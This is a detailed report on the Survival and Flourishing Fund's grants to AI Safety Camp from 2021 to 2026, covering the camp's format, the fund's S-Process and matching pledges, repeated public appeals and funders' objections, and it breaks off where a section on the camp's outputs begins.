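# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to AI Safety Camp, 2021 to 2026

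## How AI Safety Camp works and how the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a cheap, remote training program for newcomers to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Participants work in small teams on a research or policy project for about three months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, chiefly for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It backed the camp in 2021, gave it nothing in its main rounds for the next three years, and backed it again in 2025 and 2026. Those dates come from SFF's public list, which records what SFF recommended, not necessarily what donors paid.

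### The camp

The camp began in 2018. Linda Linsefors, a physicist by training, initiated it, and Remmelt Ellen, who had earlier helped found EA Netherlands, co-founded it. Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), became an organiser later. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen calls the program part incubator, where experienced researchers start collaborations that may outlive the camp, and part talent funnel, where newcomers find out whether the work suits them.

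The camp runs yearly in numbered editions. Participants in the early editions met in person, and the 3rd took place in a Spanish hotel. COVID struck during the 4th, and the organisers hurriedly moved it online. Ellen ranks the 3rd and 4th as the weakest editions so far, and both had very little funding. The camp stayed online after the pandemic, which saves the cost of venues and flights and lets people take part from their own time zone alongside a degree or a job.

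By the 9th edition, in 2024, the organisers had also handed the job of choosing teams to research leads. They used to read every application themselves, which took more time than any other part of running the camp, and they were often unsure whether an applicant suited a project that needed a particular skill. Now a research lead proposes a project, writes questions for applicants, interviews them, picks a team and works on the project with that team. The camp therefore doesn't compete with other programs for established mentors' time, but a lead may have little more experience than the team. Tristan Williams, a former research lead, commented on Ellen's appeal that the organisers had judged Williams's application largely on its idea. Williams doubted having had enough experience to lead a project at SPAR, another research program for newcomers.

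AI Safety Camp has one stream for conceptual and technical safety research and another for projects that aim to stop or slow AI development by legal, academic or campaigning routes. Ellen runs the stop-AI stream. Linsefors ran everything else in the 9th edition. Under the plans for the 11th, Kralisch would run the technical stream and Linsefors would step back to advise. The stop-AI stream had about five projects in each of 2024 and 2025, and the technical stream had roughly five times as many.

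An edition starts with a call for proposals. The organisers review each plan and help the prospective lead narrow it. They mainly assess whether the project has a theory of change, an account of how it would reduce the risk from AI if it worked. The account has to make sense under plausible assumptions, even if the organisers do not share them. They sometimes accept a project they do not yet consider a priority, provided the lead responds to feedback and puts in the time to guide the team. They decline projects that would help make AI systems more capable.

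This is a fairly loose filter. For the 9th edition, the organisers turned down a third of the proposals in the stop-AI stream and a fifth of the others. They were unpaid that year and said they had to settle for good enough. Chris Leong, who attended in 2020 and later led a project, argued in a comment on the same appeal that newcomers need a stricter standard, because participants would learn to judge impact for themselves if every project had to have a strong theory of impact. Linsefors replied that the camp already requires a theory of impact that makes sense. The two positions are compatible, since a plan can make sense and still be weak, and the rejection rates suggest that many such plans get through.

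Once the organisers have settled the list of projects, people apply to join them. The 10th edition drew 405 applications for 32 projects. Project leads interview applicants and choose their teams; for planning, the organisers assume three team members per lead. The teams then work part-time for three months. Leong's team met weekly, and Leong says the meetings got work done that would otherwise have been put off. The output varies by project and may be a paper or, as with one 9th-edition team, a submission to a European Union consultation on AI rules.

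Most of the cost is pay. Before the 10th edition the organisers drew up two model budgets for a remote camp:

| | Minimal edition | Full edition |
|---|---|---|
| Software and similar | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Organisers' salaries | $56,000 (two people, four months) | $126,000 (three people, six months) |
| Stipends | none | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

Both budgets allow $7,000 a month for each organiser. Under the minimal budget, the organisers get the projects started but give the teams no continuous support, and they have no time to evaluate the edition or improve the next. Stipends are $1,500 for a research lead and $1,000 for a team member, which comes to $180,000 for the 40 leads and 120 members in the full budget, slightly less than the organisers' own figure. A full edition would cost about $2,000 per participant. A minimal edition would cost under $400 per participant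 if it drew about 150 people, as the 9th edition did.

When money is short, the camp cuts stipends first. It offers them only to people who indicate that the money would help their work. It pays research leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then the remaining team members. In the 10th edition, it had no funds for that last group. Ellen argues that stipends help participants commit to the work and let young researchers drop their side jobs. Williams, otherwise a firm supporter of the camp, thought it was reasonable to doubt whether stipends make sense.

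The organisers have worked both with and without pay. The camp had three salaried staff until June 2023, when it had to freeze a year of their salaries after the collapse of FTX. Money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had funded some earlier grants to the camp. The operations coordinator left. Linsefors and Ellen ran the 9th edition as volunteers and were still unpaid after it finished. For the 10th, they raised roughly enough for the minimal budget, which is nearly all salary. For the 11th, Ellen's basic plan set aside $30,500 each for two organisers.

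### From application to speculation grant

SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, recruits independent people to assess them, and passes their recommendations to donors, who decide what to give. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set it up with Tallinn's support, and it started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had donated to another charity. Tallinn has remained the main donor, though SFF's 2026 list also includes Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

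Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fill in a single form, which is open all year. The form enters them in the next full round and also requests a speculation grant, a smaller and faster award that one person can approve alone. About 40 people, whom SFF calls Speculators, have budgets for these grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reports a typical budget of $400,000 and a shortest possible wait of one week.

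A speculation grant also guarantees its holder a place in the full round. An evaluator can admit an applicant without one, but this is rare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95 percent of evaluated applications have a speculation grant.

Money from a Speculator works as an advance on the next round's recommendation. If a project receives $Y from a Speculator and the next round recommends $Z, SFF recommends a further max(0, Z − Y). For example, a project that has already received $20,000 and is recommended for $100,000 gets another $80,000. If the round recommends nothing, the project keeps its $20,000. AISC was in roughly this position before its 2025 grant.

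Speculators have a reason to predict which grants the round's evaluators will value, because SFF later tops up their budgets accordingly. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The evaluators value the grant at 33,000 "first dollars", a unit equal to the most valuable dollar in the round. Tallinn has chosen to pay out three times that value, so the Speculator receives a top-up of $99,000, bringing the budget to $249,000. Speculators can still back a project that the evaluators will probably dislike, at the expense of their future budgets.

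### The S-Process round

The full round uses the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Its evaluators, called Recommenders, change from round to round. In 2025 there were twelve: six in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrated authority, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with people who lack power. SFF introduced the two smaller tracks in 2024, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Recommenders in every track can assess any eligible application. They must skim all applications that hold a speculation grant, but they do not have to evaluate each one fully.

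In the 2021 version of the process, each Recommender entered the value of an applicant's first dollar of funding, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curve of the decline in between. The Recommenders then discussed their figures in several long meetings and revised them. Tallinn entered similar curves for the Recommenders, which determined how much money each one directed. The software allocated the money in steps of $1,000. Each $1,000 went to whichever applicant its Recommender valued most at the margin, given what all applicants had already been allocated.

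In a hypothetical round, three Recommenders direct $60,000 each, and only two projects apply, a camp and a large laboratory. Ana values the camp's first dollar at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. She values the laboratory's first dollar at 4. Ben and Carla value it at 6 and see no value in the camp. For all three, the value of further money to the laboratory falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. Ana's whole $60,000 goes to the camp, because she values each further dollar there at more than 4 until the camp has received $60,000. Ben's and Carla's combined $120,000 goes to the laboratory. The camp receives $60,000 even though two of the three Recommenders wanted to give it nothing.

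If SFF had averaged the same opinions, the camp's first dollar would have scored 3.3 and the laboratory's 5.3. The laboratory would still have scored about 4.4 after receiving the entire $180,000, so the camp would have received nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that please everybody. Since 2024, however, each main round has also included a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves average everyone else's. In 2025 it accounted for about a tenth of the $34.33 million recommended. AISC's recommendation that year came entirely from the Freedom Track, with none from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. This is what one would expect if the camp had a few strong supporters, but the figures are totals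 for each track, so they don't show how many of the three Freedom Track Recommenders wanted to fund it.

Enthusiasm also brings an applicant less money in a crowded round. With ten good applicants, Ana's money would have run out sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, recalled in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (thezvi, 2024) seeing few great opportunities in 2021 and being able to fund all the good ones, then finding more than twice as many applications three years later. The next year, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) reported still more good applicants, many of them growing beyond what the fund could support.

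Tallinn can override the algorithm's results. He can adjust the final amounts, fund a project that the process did not select, or drop a recommendation that proves too difficult to carry out. A round takes six to eight months, and grantees receive the money only after SFF announces the results. This is a long wait for a program whose organisers may need to look for other jobs in the meantime.

### Matching pledges and receiving charities

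Since 2025, applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have been able to ask for part of their money as a matching pledge, which SFF's donor pays only if the applicant raises donations elsewhere. The applicant chooses a matching rate from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar, a deadline, a fundraising target and a baseline amount to receive as an ordinary grant. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives an example with a baseline of $35,000, a rate of $2 for each outside dollar and a target of $50,000, which caps the pledge at $100,000. If the recommended total is $100,000, the first $35,000 is an ordinary grant and the other $65,000 is a pledge. If the total is only $20,000, all of it is an ordinary grant.

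Applicants accept this risk because it improves their chances. The algorithm estimates how much outside money a pledge would attract and how much this raises the expected value of funding the project, then scales up every Recommender's curve for the project by that same factor. Low matching rates bring the biggest boost, but the money is hardest to collect. At 25 cents to the dollar, a project must raise $40,000 to claim $10,000, the least that SFF will pay out in a quarter. AISC chose a rate of 1 to 1 in 2025.

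Projects that fall short of their target can still claim a match for what they raised. The donations must arrive between the announcement and the deadline, and they cannot come from Tallinn or any organization he funds. The pledge is not legally binding. A speculation grant reduces the ordinary part of a recommendation before it reduces the pledge, so a project that has already spent the grant may find that most of the remaining money depends on its own fundraising.

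SFF can recommend money to an individual or an informal non-profit project only if a registered charity has agreed to receive it, and the applicant must have that agreement before applying. SFF lists this charity as the "receiving charity". AISC's was Rethink Charity for the 2021 grant and Ashgro, Inc. for the 2025 and 2026 grants.

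## From the first grant to repeated appeals, 2021 to early 2025

### The 2021 grants and the FTX money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first recommended a grant for AI Safety Camp in the second of its two 2021 rounds. The grant was $130,000 of Tallinn's money, and the grants SFF lists for that round total about $9.6 million. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had already awarded the camp $85,000 that spring, the fifth-largest of the 27 grants in its *May 2021* (2021) report. The LTFF pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money.

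Ellen also recalls $35,000 from "SFP" that year. The initials probably stand for Survival and Flourishing Projects, a small program related to SFF, but SFF's list has no matching entry. If the donors paid all three grants in full, the camp received $250,000 from the 2021 awards.

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange, awarded the camp $290,000. FTX went bankrupt that November. A bankrupt company's estate can demand the return of money the company gave away before it failed (a clawback), so the organisers froze $255,000, slightly more than the three 2021 grants combined. Early in 2023 they asked Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, to replace the FTX money, but it declined.

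From June 2023 the camp could no longer pay its staff, so Linsefors and Ellen ran the 9th edition as volunteers. According to their appeal on Manifund, a website where projects raise donations in public, they still had $99,000 from SFF, but only for participants' stipends. This was presumably what remained of the 2021 grant. SFF lists that grant as general support, so it is unclear who imposed the restriction.

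The 9th edition went ahead in January 2024 on these terms. The organisers had opened applications for 29 projects, and 26 of them started, with 130 participants. Ellen later gave a figure of about 150, which probably includes the research leads.

### The first appeal

The organisers published a funding case in December 2023. On Manifund they set a minimum of $28,000, about half the cost of even a minimal edition, below which all the offers would lapse. Linsefors thought Ellen had chosen the figure hoping that more money would come through other channels, and said she would probably quit after a camp run on that amount alone.

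A month later, five donors had offered $7,000, and Lucius Bushnaq had separately given €5,000. Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had entered the field through the camp's 6th edition. Ellen, who posts as Remmelt, wrote a blunter appeal with Linsefors, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024). They said they had no personal savings left to support themselves through more unpaid work and would not run a 10th edition without funding.

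The warning worked, but slowly, and the organisers had to ask Manifund for two more weeks. By January 2025, the appeal had raised about $65,500. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, was pleased that the money had come from many members of the community rather than one established funder. The transactions on Ellen's Manifund account show 29 gifts up to that point, but two of them, of $15,000 each, made up nearly half the total.

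In about August 2024, Ellen announced that the organisers had "found funds" for their back pay and for the 10th edition's salaries. She did not name the source in the update. The appeal cannot have been the only source, because the camp raised about $103,000 from all sources in the twelve months to January 2025. Ellen later put the cost of the 10th edition at $189,000 ($110,000 for three organisers, $76,000 for stipends and the rest for software and reimbursements), and the back pay was additional.

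Money that the organisers had frozen after FTX's collapse would fill this gap, and unspent stipend money from SFF might too. Ellen has not confirmed either explanation, and doesn't mention the frozen $255,000 in the appeal for the 11th edition. What happened to that money is therefore unknown. Donors were then deciding whether to rescue the camp, and with that information they would have known how close it was to closing.

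### No grant from SFF's main rounds

SFF's list has no entry for AI Safety Camp in any of the five main rounds from the first half of 2022 to 2024. The list leaves out unsuccessful applications, so it doesn't show how often the camp applied. In 2022 the camp had FTX money and less need to apply. By late 2023 the organisers had reported that an SFF evaluator was unenthusiastic.

SFF was willing to fund training during these years. In 2024 it recommended $639,000 for MATS, a program that places selected trainees with established researchers. It also recommended $184,000 for AI Standards Lab, which had begun as a camp project, and a partner organisation.

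The camp itself received $30,000 in speculation grants in 2024, which do not appear in the list. It then received no further recommendation in the main round. Ellen reported two pieces of feedback. One person wrote, "I'm a big believer in this project", and hoped the camp would get a lot of support. The other was a general explanation that SFF was swamped with about 100 projects, and that money was tighter since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community, the circle around the forum LessWrong.

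It's hard to know how much weight to give the praise, partly because it may have come from a Speculator with no vote in the main round. Zvi Mowshowitz did have a vote in 2024, and that November he publicly called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing" and said he would start with it if he were going to back a talent funnel. But a Recommender can consider a program the best of its kind and still prefer to fund another kind of work, and in a crowded round this is enough to leave the program with nothing.

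### The second appeal

By January 2025 the organisers needed money for an 11th edition. Remmelt (2025), in *We don't want to post again*, linked to a new appeal on Manifund. It had four tiers:

| Amount raised | What the organisers would do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | Support 10 projects, without an official edition |
| $40,000 | Run the 11th edition with two paid organisers and 25 projects |
| $70,000 | Pay a third organiser and take 35 projects |
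| $300,000 | Pay stipends and take 40 projects |

The lowest tier was also the minimum the appeal had to raise, with a deadline of February 1. It would have given Ellen and Kralisch a basic income of $18,000 each so that they didn't have to take other jobs that year. One donor offered $500 because of the alumni's comments, despite wondering why larger funders hadn't given. The donor considered this question less pressing because the offer would take effect only if others gave about thirty times as much.

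Ellen's page shows that the public appeal raised $45,115 against a goal of $300,000, and it again depended on two people. The first 17 gifts came to $7,980. The next, for $12,020, brought the total to exactly $20,000, and a gift of $20,000 then doubled it. This gave the camp the $40,000 it needed for the 11th edition, and the round numbers suggest that its largest donors were aiming for that tier. Most of the remaining $5,115 came months later in a single gift from Bushnaq.

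### Why funders declined

According to Ellen, the camp's main evaluator at both LTFF and SFF was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong. The two funders' refusals in 2023 are therefore weaker evidence against the camp than two separate assessments would have been, although other SFF Recommenders could still have directed money to it.

The organisers told donors that Habryka had first said he had been too busy for a proper evaluation, and that he guessed he wasn't very interested in most of the projects or in the stop-AI stream. He later explained LTFF's decision more fully. He had looked directly at the research leads and their teams, because the camp now relied so heavily on them, and he felt unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. He still thought well of LTFF's earlier grants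 to the camp, but he expected much less of the editions after 2021 because the research leads seemed markedly worse than in past years.

This is a serious objection to relying on the camp's track record. Most of the alumni whose careers the organisers could point to had attended before research leads took over the choice of teams, so good results under the old format are weaker evidence about the new one. Bushnaq disagreed. He had only glanced at the 2024 projects, but they seemed no worse on average than the ones established mentors had proposed for his own edition. Linsefors pointed out that Habryka's view was one person's opinion, and that he had changed his mind at the same time as AI safety funding fell after FTX collapsed. She thought the new format might simply produce fewer projects to his taste.

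In January 2025, Habryka gave a different main reason, his doubts about Ellen. He considered stopping AI a reasonable aim, but he had lost confidence in Ellen's judgement and found Ellen's technical arguments incomprehensible. He said that he might otherwise have filled the funding gap himself, and that he had heard several people hesitate to join the camp because of Ellen.

The arguments are meant to show that nobody could control a highly capable, self-sufficient AI system well enough to keep it safe in the long run. In one short version, Ellen says that a system needs more components as it grows more intelligent, and that the ways these can interact with each other and their surroundings multiply faster than its intelligence. Ellen had promoted work on this by Forrest Landry, a former Pentagon engineer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that scientists would probably regard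 one such text as crankery. Ellen admitted to sharing some posts before they were ready, but complained that critics were dismissing an unfamiliar argument on first impressions. Bushnaq had discussed it with Ellen for many hours and remained unconvinced. He supported the camp anyway because his own edition had been excellent, even though Ellen was already posting such material at the time.

SFF recommended $170,000 for this line of research in 2022 and $135,000 in 2024, in rounds that gave the camp nothing. At least some of its evaluators evidently considered the work worth funding, so a dislike of Ellen's ideas cannot fully explain SFF's refusals. But an SFF grant needs only one enthusiastic Recommender, so these grants don't show that the arguments are sound, or that the evaluators in general trusted Ellen to run a training program.

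Linsefors replied that Ellen's views had little effect on most of the camp. Each organiser could accept projects independently, Ellen had not accepted any that Linsefors would have rejected, and the organisers left the research itself to the leads. Linsefors also doubted that the camp could survive without Ellen, as other organisers had come and gone. Linsefors had stopped writing grant applications after bad experiences with them, so Ellen did nearly all the fundraising, even though some funders objected to her.

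Other doubts concerned the stop-AI stream itself. A participant from 2021 worried that careless advocacy would make people in AI safety look uninformed, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual some of the stream's views were. Ellen answered by describing the stream's four projects in the 9th edition. One would specify the setting an AI model is designed for, another would report on misuses of generative AI, and a third would help creative professionals bring lawsuits. The fourth would assess possible campaigns aimed at the US Congress, without running any. Ellen had hesitated over that project and accepted it on condition that its lead found people with experience in policy communication.

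Chen gave $1,000 to the 11th edition but decided against giving more, partly because he disliked the polarisation he associated with calls to stop or pause AI. He was also unsure whether he opposed faster development. Careful scoping would not have helped with a donor like him, because the disagreement was about the goal. Ellen replied that most of the camp's projects were technical and slower development would give alignment researchers more time.

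Open Philanthropy's reasons are less clear. Ellen offered three guesses. The first was that the foundation's programs favoured university courses, people early in their careers and schemes that select for exceptional talent, none of which fitted the camp. The second was that its staff had never approached the camp about a grant outside those programs. The third was that Ellen had publicly and harshly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting companies that were building advanced AI. A former participant later suggested that the organisers' involvement in protests made the camp politically impossible for Open Philanthropy to fund. The head of the team that had evaluated the camp said the protests had played no part in the decision, but did not say what the reasons were.

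### The organisers' case

Linsefors defended the camp's low bar as a deliberate choice. A program like MATS looks for the best trainees and gives them the best mentors, and she recommended it to anyone who could get in. But after it has chosen its trainees, there are still dozens of people able to lead a project and hundreds worth teaching. She argued that anyone who thinks only such selective programs should exist must believe that only top talent matters and that the programs never reject anyone worth accepting. She suspected that the first belief was wrong and found the second absurd. Some of the camp's participants later got into MATS, which suggests that its selectors miss some good candidates at first.

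She applied the same reasoning to projects. The solution to alignment might be something nobody has thought of yet, so the camp should let people pursue their own ideas. The projects do not have to compete, because each new lead adds the capacity to run another. She expected each reader to dislike most of the projects on the list, though not the same ones. Even a mediocre project would probably teach its team more than they would learn alone. The organisers were strictest about projects that might do harm.

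This is a good argument for running such a camp, but a funder who likes only a fifth of the projects has to help pay for the rest. The former participant urged the organisers to let donors fund only technical research or only advocacy. Ellen resisted splitting the budget, fearing that the organisers would divide into factions with separate fundraising and unequal pay. The organisers spent more than half of their time on work for the whole camp in any case. As a compromise, they told donors of more than $15,000 that they could choose what to fund, but smaller donors did not get this option.

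The organisers conceded most of the criticism of stipends. John Salter, commenting on the January 2025 appeal, suspected that stipends made up over 80 percent of the cost and under 20 percent of the benefit. Linsefors, commenting on Remmelt's post, calculated that they were 76 percent of the fully funded budget and agreed that they provided not much more than 20 percent of the value. She would still pay them to people in low-income countries, but otherwise thought it better to save the money for future editions. The 10th edition came close to this policy, offering stipends to 42 team members from low-income countries and turning down 81 other requests. Still, the $300,000 goal stayed at the top of the fundraising page. One commenter thought it put off small donors, who might not notice that $15,000 would be enough to keep the organisers working.

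The same commenter warned that the organisers could not keep announcing the last AI Safety Camp, and that donors would want a plan for a program that could cover its costs. Linsefors answered that most of the proposed reforms were guesswork, and that she wanted better evidence before changing the program to please funders. She argued that the camp had found money every year by running what its organisers considered the best program, and that the funding climate might improve. Her point about the record was fair, but that record also gave donors a reason to discount the next warning, especially since the organisers had found the money for their back pay within months of the first one.

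Ellen answered that the appeals resulted from unstable funding. The program received a large grant in some years and almost nothing in others, so the organisers could not commit fully or plan more than one edition ahead. If they left for other jobs, someone would have to rebuild the program from scratch, which would cost more than keeping it going. As evidence, Ellen cited the 3rd and 4th editions, which were weak and poorly funded. But Ellen was also burned out during the 3rd, and the pandemic disrupted the 4th, so the two editions don't show how much difference steady funding would have made.

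## The fund's return, 2025 and 2026

### The 2025 recommendation

AI Safety Camp had just raised enough through public fundraising for a modest 11th edition when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) held its 2025 round. This time SFF recommended $200,000 of Tallinn's money for the camp: $90,000 as an ordinary grant and up to $110,000 as a matching pledge, both through Ashgro. SFF counted a $20,000 speculation grant the camp had already received towards the ordinary grant, which left $70,000 in new money that did not depend on other donors.

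SFF had expected to distribute between $10 million and $20 million that year, but it recommended $34.33 million. The gap was widest in the Freedom Track, the source of the camp's grant. SFF had expected that track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but its three Recommenders directed $13.99 million. A Recommender with a bigger budget can fund lower-ranked projects, so the camp could have received its grant even if no one rated it more highly than before.

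Mowshowitz was one of those three Recommenders. His public praise for the camp makes him the most likely to have championed it, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. The six Main Track Recommenders directed nothing to the camp. MATS, by contrast, received $289,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the other two tracks.

SFF lets Recommenders publicly disown a recommendation they object to. In 2025 they did this for two other grantees but not for the camp. The lack of a public objection is mildly reassuring given the earlier objections to Ellen, though a Recommender who was merely unimpressed would have had little reason to make one.

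### Raising the match

More than half of the camp's recommendation depended on outside gifts, compared with about 28 percent of the money in the whole round. SFF uses matching pledges partly to make grantees less dependent on the S-Process.

Tallinn pledged to match gifts to the camp one to one, so $40,000 in gifts would release another $40,000 from him. With the ordinary grant, the camp would then have $170,000. It needed $110,000 in gifts to release the whole pledge, which would bring the total to $310,000. Tallinn would not match gifts beyond the first $110,000.

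The camp's two previous public appeals had together raised about $110,600, and it now had to raise almost the same amount again from donors by March 31, 2026. Nearly all the money from those appeals had arrived too early to count. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) might not have counted either, because gifts from organisations Tallinn funds are ineligible, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended his money for LTFF in 2021 and 2023.

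The organisers made the match a main selling point of their next Manifund appeal, for the 12th edition. They told donors that up to $90,000 of the pledge remained, so earlier gifts had accounted for about $20,000. Anyone who gave through Manifund also had to email the organisers a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them, and the camp could lose the match on a gift if the donor didn't do this.

By a later count, $50,000 of the pledge was still available, which implies that donors had released about $60,000. The final amount should be between about $60,000 and $110,000. SFF's list shows only the full pledge, so it doesn't narrow this range.

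Under the rules of the match, an eligible gift of $1,000 entitled the camp to another $1,000 that it could not otherwise claim, as long as part of the pledge remained. This made the offer more meaningful than many matching offers, which donors are often right to suspect because the person offering the match may intend to give the money anyway. Tallinn would presumably have given any unclaimed money to another project, so the match changed where his money went more than how much he gave.

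### The 12th edition

The new appeal had two tiers. The first, up to $126,000, would cover the basic costs of the 12th edition, including the organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The second, up to $180,000, would give the organisers enough money to plan further ahead, and they would try to hire another organiser. The $180,000 is twice the $90,000 left in the pledge, so they may have been hoping for $90,000 in gifts and an equal match.

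A year earlier, the organisers had offered to run the 11th edition for $40,000. Their figure for basic costs had since tripled, and they were no longer asking for the minimum they could manage on. They did not mention stipends in either tier.

The organisers also planned to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously before accepting them. This partly answers Leong, who had wanted a stricter standard for projects, and Habryka, who had been unimpressed by the research leads. But the organisers only stated an intention, and did not set out a new test in the appeal or say how many more proposals they expected to turn down.

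Their other plan was to incubate projects in areas they considered crucial and neglected, particularly projects to slow AI development. They did not say in the appeal how many projects they would support or for how long. Incubation would presumably commit the camp to a project for longer than the usual three months. Supporting work to slow AI might also put off donors who, like Chen, are wary of calls to stop or pause it. Ellen's answer to him, that most of the camp's projects were technical, would be weaker if the camp put its extra effort into projects to slow AI.

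The 11th edition was already running when some of the donations came in. One donor, Erik Leklem, was a participant leaving a career in the US government that had included work on national security and AI governance. Leklem had joined a team studying how to design mass movements for safe AI, and in a comment on the fundraising page credited the camp with encouraging a full-time move into AI safety. The comment shows that the edition went ahead and attracted at least one experienced professional as well as students, but praise from one grateful participant isn't good evidence of how the other teams fared.

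If the camp stays on its yearly schedule, the 12th edition should start in early 2027. The organisers are better able to pay for it than they were for the 9th, 10th or 11th, because SFF supported the camp again in 2026.

### A second funder

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $90,000 outright and a $28,000 matching pledge from Tallinn, and $137,000 outright from Dustin Moskovitz. The total is $255,000, of which only the matching pledge, 11 percent, depends on outside gifts.

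Moskovitz had never appeared in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list before. The fund had announced the round with Tallinn as its Funder and an estimated $20 million to $40 million to distribute, and its list does not explain how Moskovitz came to join. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, had been an additional funder in several early rounds. Moskovitz is a funder of about 70 of the roughly 115 entries for 2026, so the camp was not a special case.

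Moskovitz's contribution is still a striking change for the camp, since his foundation, Open Philanthropy, refused to fund it in 2023, and the organisers' protests were one suspected reason. In 2026, SFF recommended his money for both the camp and PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a pause in AI development and was to receive $480,000 of it. Evidently he does not rule out funding such groups. But funders in the S-Process can leave most of the choices to Recommenders, so these grants may not reflect his own opinion of either organisation. They also do not show why Open Philanthropy's staff refused the camp.

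It is also unclear how closely anyone examined the camp. Mowshowitz, again a Recommender, recalled in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he had more money and much better projects to choose from than before. He wrote that SFF expected each Recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, and that more than 200 applications remained after an initial filter. That works out at about nine minutes per application. He consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt he had far too little time, even though he had evaluated many of the applicants in earlier rounds. Such a process probably favours programs that Recommenders already know, and it leaves them little time to check whether a long-running program has got better or worse.

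The outright grant of $227,000 is $47,000 more than the upper tier of the 12th-edition appeal and would have covered the whole 10th edition, which cost $189,000. It is less than the $313,000 that the organisers once budgeted for a full edition with stipends for everyone. After $128,000 for salaries and software, it would leave $99,000 for stipends, a little over half of what that budget allowed. If donors give the $28,000 needed to claim the pledge, the camp will have $283,000.

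SFF lists the grant as general support and does not tie it to an edition. The organisers could spend it on the 12th edition, save some for the 13th, or use it for incubation.

### The money in total

SFF's main-round recommendations for AI Safety Camp are as follows:

| Round | Funder | Outright | Matching pledge | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $130,000 | none | Rethink Charity |
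| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $90,000 | $110,000 | Ashgro, Inc. |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $90,000 | $28,000 | Ashgro, Inc. |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $137,000 | none | Ashgro, Inc. |
| **Total** | | **$447,000** | **$138,000** | |

Outright grants and pledges total $585,000, of which $137,000 is from Moskovitz and the rest from Tallinn. More than three-quarters of the total dates from 2025 and 2026, so the camp built most of its track record before most of this money arrived.

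Speculation grants need separate treatment to avoid counting money twice:

| Year | Speculation grants | Did a main round absorb them? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30,000 | No. SFF made no main-round recommendation that year, so this money is additional to the $585,000. |
| 2025 | $20,000 | Yes. It is part of the $90,000 outright. |

SFF's list doesn't show whether the camp also received one before the 2026 round. If it did, SFF would normally deduct it in the same way. Including the 2024 grants, the camp could have received at most $615,000 from all these awards, if the donors paid every grant and the camp claimed both pledges in full.

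### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

In August 2026, while SFF's round was still under way, LTFF, the camp's other early backer, announced that it was closing. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the fund managers' wish to move on to other work, now that many more funders support AI safety. Some of the grants that most excited LTFF's head had also been legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund.

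The camp lost little directly, since LTFF had already turned it down in 2023. It is unclear whether LTFF's successors will be more receptive. About $0.9 million of LTFF's remaining money was to go to the new Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) expected most grants to be under $150,000 and included field-building in the fund's scope, meaning the work of bringing people and organisations into a field. The camp does field-building, and its basic budget of $126,000 would be below $150,000.

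AI Safety Camp fits the new fund less well in other ways. The fund mainly wants to support people starting something, whereas the camp is preparing for its 12th edition. Lundin also argued that AI safety has plenty of ways to find and train people but too few ways to start new organisations. A funder who agrees would probably prefer the incubation plan to another ordinary edition.

LTFF's managers planned to distribute the other $2.8 million or so, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a version of the S-Process. Habryka runs it and is one of its evaluators. The camp could still get a grant there despite his doubts about it and Ellen, because neither evaluators nor funders can block a grant that someone else wants to make. The platform also accepts applications continuously, with a round planned every three months, which would suit organisers who have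 had to wait most of a year for an answer from SFF.

The camp can apply to more places for money than it could in 2023, but some of them share funders. When Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, its largest prospective funders were Tallinn, with $10 million if others gave as much, and Moskovitz, with about $5 million. If either lost interest in programs like AI Safety Camp, the camp could lose support on both platforms at once.

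## What the camps produced

### Four projects

In January 2025, Ellen listed seven papers that came out of AI Safety Camp. Much of the work on any of them may have happened after the three-month camp, sometimes with help from people who never attended.

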